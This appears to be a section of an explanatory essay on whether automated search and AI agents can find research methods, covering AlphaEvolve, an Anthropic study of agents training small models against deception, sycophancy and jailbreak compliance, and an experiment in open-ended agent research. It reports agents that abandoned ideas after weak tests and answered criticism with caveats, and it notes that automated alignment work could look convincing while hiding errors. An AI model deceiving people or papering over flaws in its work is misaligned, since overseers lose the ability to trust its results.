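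### Language models as a source of candidates

Random changes to a program usually break it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has language models propose the changes instead. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications including data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design. This search is less clearly theory-free, because language models are trained on a great deal of theory and their proposals may draw on it.

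Writing the evaluator can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The search itself may be getting cheaper, though that doesn't reduce the experts' work of defining the score. *CodeEvolve* (2025) notes that such systems typically need closed models and a lot of computing, but its own open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

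### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

At Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this kind of search to safety in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the result with the other agents.

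On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, while one that closes 40 per cent on all three gets 40 per cent. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

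The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize, so a search that relied on a single convenient score could easily have chosen a bad method.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for that long would have cost about $130, not counting the cost of the processors. At $150 an hour, a single human idea could cost up to $1,200.

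Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers who took part couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The human researchers may also not represent the strongest in the field.

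The agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. In one run without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap, down from 29.4 per cent with it. Some of the cost of that literature should therefore be included in the cost of the agents' methods.

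### Two questions without a score

The same model did much worse on research that had no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one paper at a time. Each time, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional money for experiments. The original authors graded the agent's two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

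The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

One of the two questions is close to the subject of safety tools. It was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. The expert reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other searches described here were for learning algorithms, optimizers, programs or training methods. None was for an attribution method or a training diagnostic,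 so their successes are only indirect evidence that a machine could find one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but newer models may do better. The comparison with the alignment study isn't controlled, since the agents in that study could test about 150 methods for each failure. But they could test that many because each test took about half an hour and needed no human judge.

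### Which safety tools had a cheap score

The successful searches used very different numbers of candidates.

| Search | Starting point | Candidates | Time to test one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | empty programs | roughly $10^{13}$ | under a thousandth of a second |
| Lion | AdamW | 20,000 to 30,000 tested in each search | up to 20 minutes |
| Alignment failures | published research | about 150 for each failure | about 30 minutes of training, plus evaluation |

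When each test takes longer, searchers can run fewer tests and have to start closer to the answer. In every case, a computer could calculate the score without human help, and people had reason to trust the score.

Scaling laws and learning-rate rules had such a score from the start, which was the loss of the next model. Cook could check influence estimates for regression by refitting the model, but by the time Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks, retraining took a lot of compute and, on large networks, gave misleading results. Integrated gradients had no agreed score in 2016, and theorists supplied the exact values for checking estimates of the learning coefficient.

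TRAK is the derived tool that automated search could most plausibly have found, because the LDS already existed. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues needed three minutes to train five models and compute TRAK's scores. At that rate, testing 25,000 formulas would take about 52 days on one A100 processor, and reusing the trained models would save most of that time. The search for Lion took far more computation. But the winning formula might have worked only on small images, as many of the optimizers in the Lion search worked only on small models.

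Without a reliable score, more automation could make matters worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Cheaper mathematics

AI lowers the cost of theory as well as search. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from one of its models, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. According to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's public prices, or $200 each. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

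The $2,000 doesn't include the work of preparing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help. Checking proofs can also be expensive. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research-level problems, reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

A formal check, in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, is the theorist's equivalent of a quick, trustworthy score. But it only confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Formally checking the proofs about TRAK's error, for example, wouldn't make them apply to large networks, which violate their assumptions. Other people had also already posed the ten problems, whereas Bae and colleagues had to work out what influence functions predict before they could analyse the error.

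Even so, AI could reduce the cost of theory by more than the cost of search. In the earlier invented example, a funder who pays for everything spends 110 person-years on the theory route and 25 on the search. Suppose that computing accounts for 15 of those 25, that the theory route is all human work, and that AI cuts the cost of human work by nine-tenths. Theory then costs 11 and the search costs 16, so theory becomes the cheaper route. The search would remain cheaper if the theory also needed large experiments to test its assumptions, as μP did.
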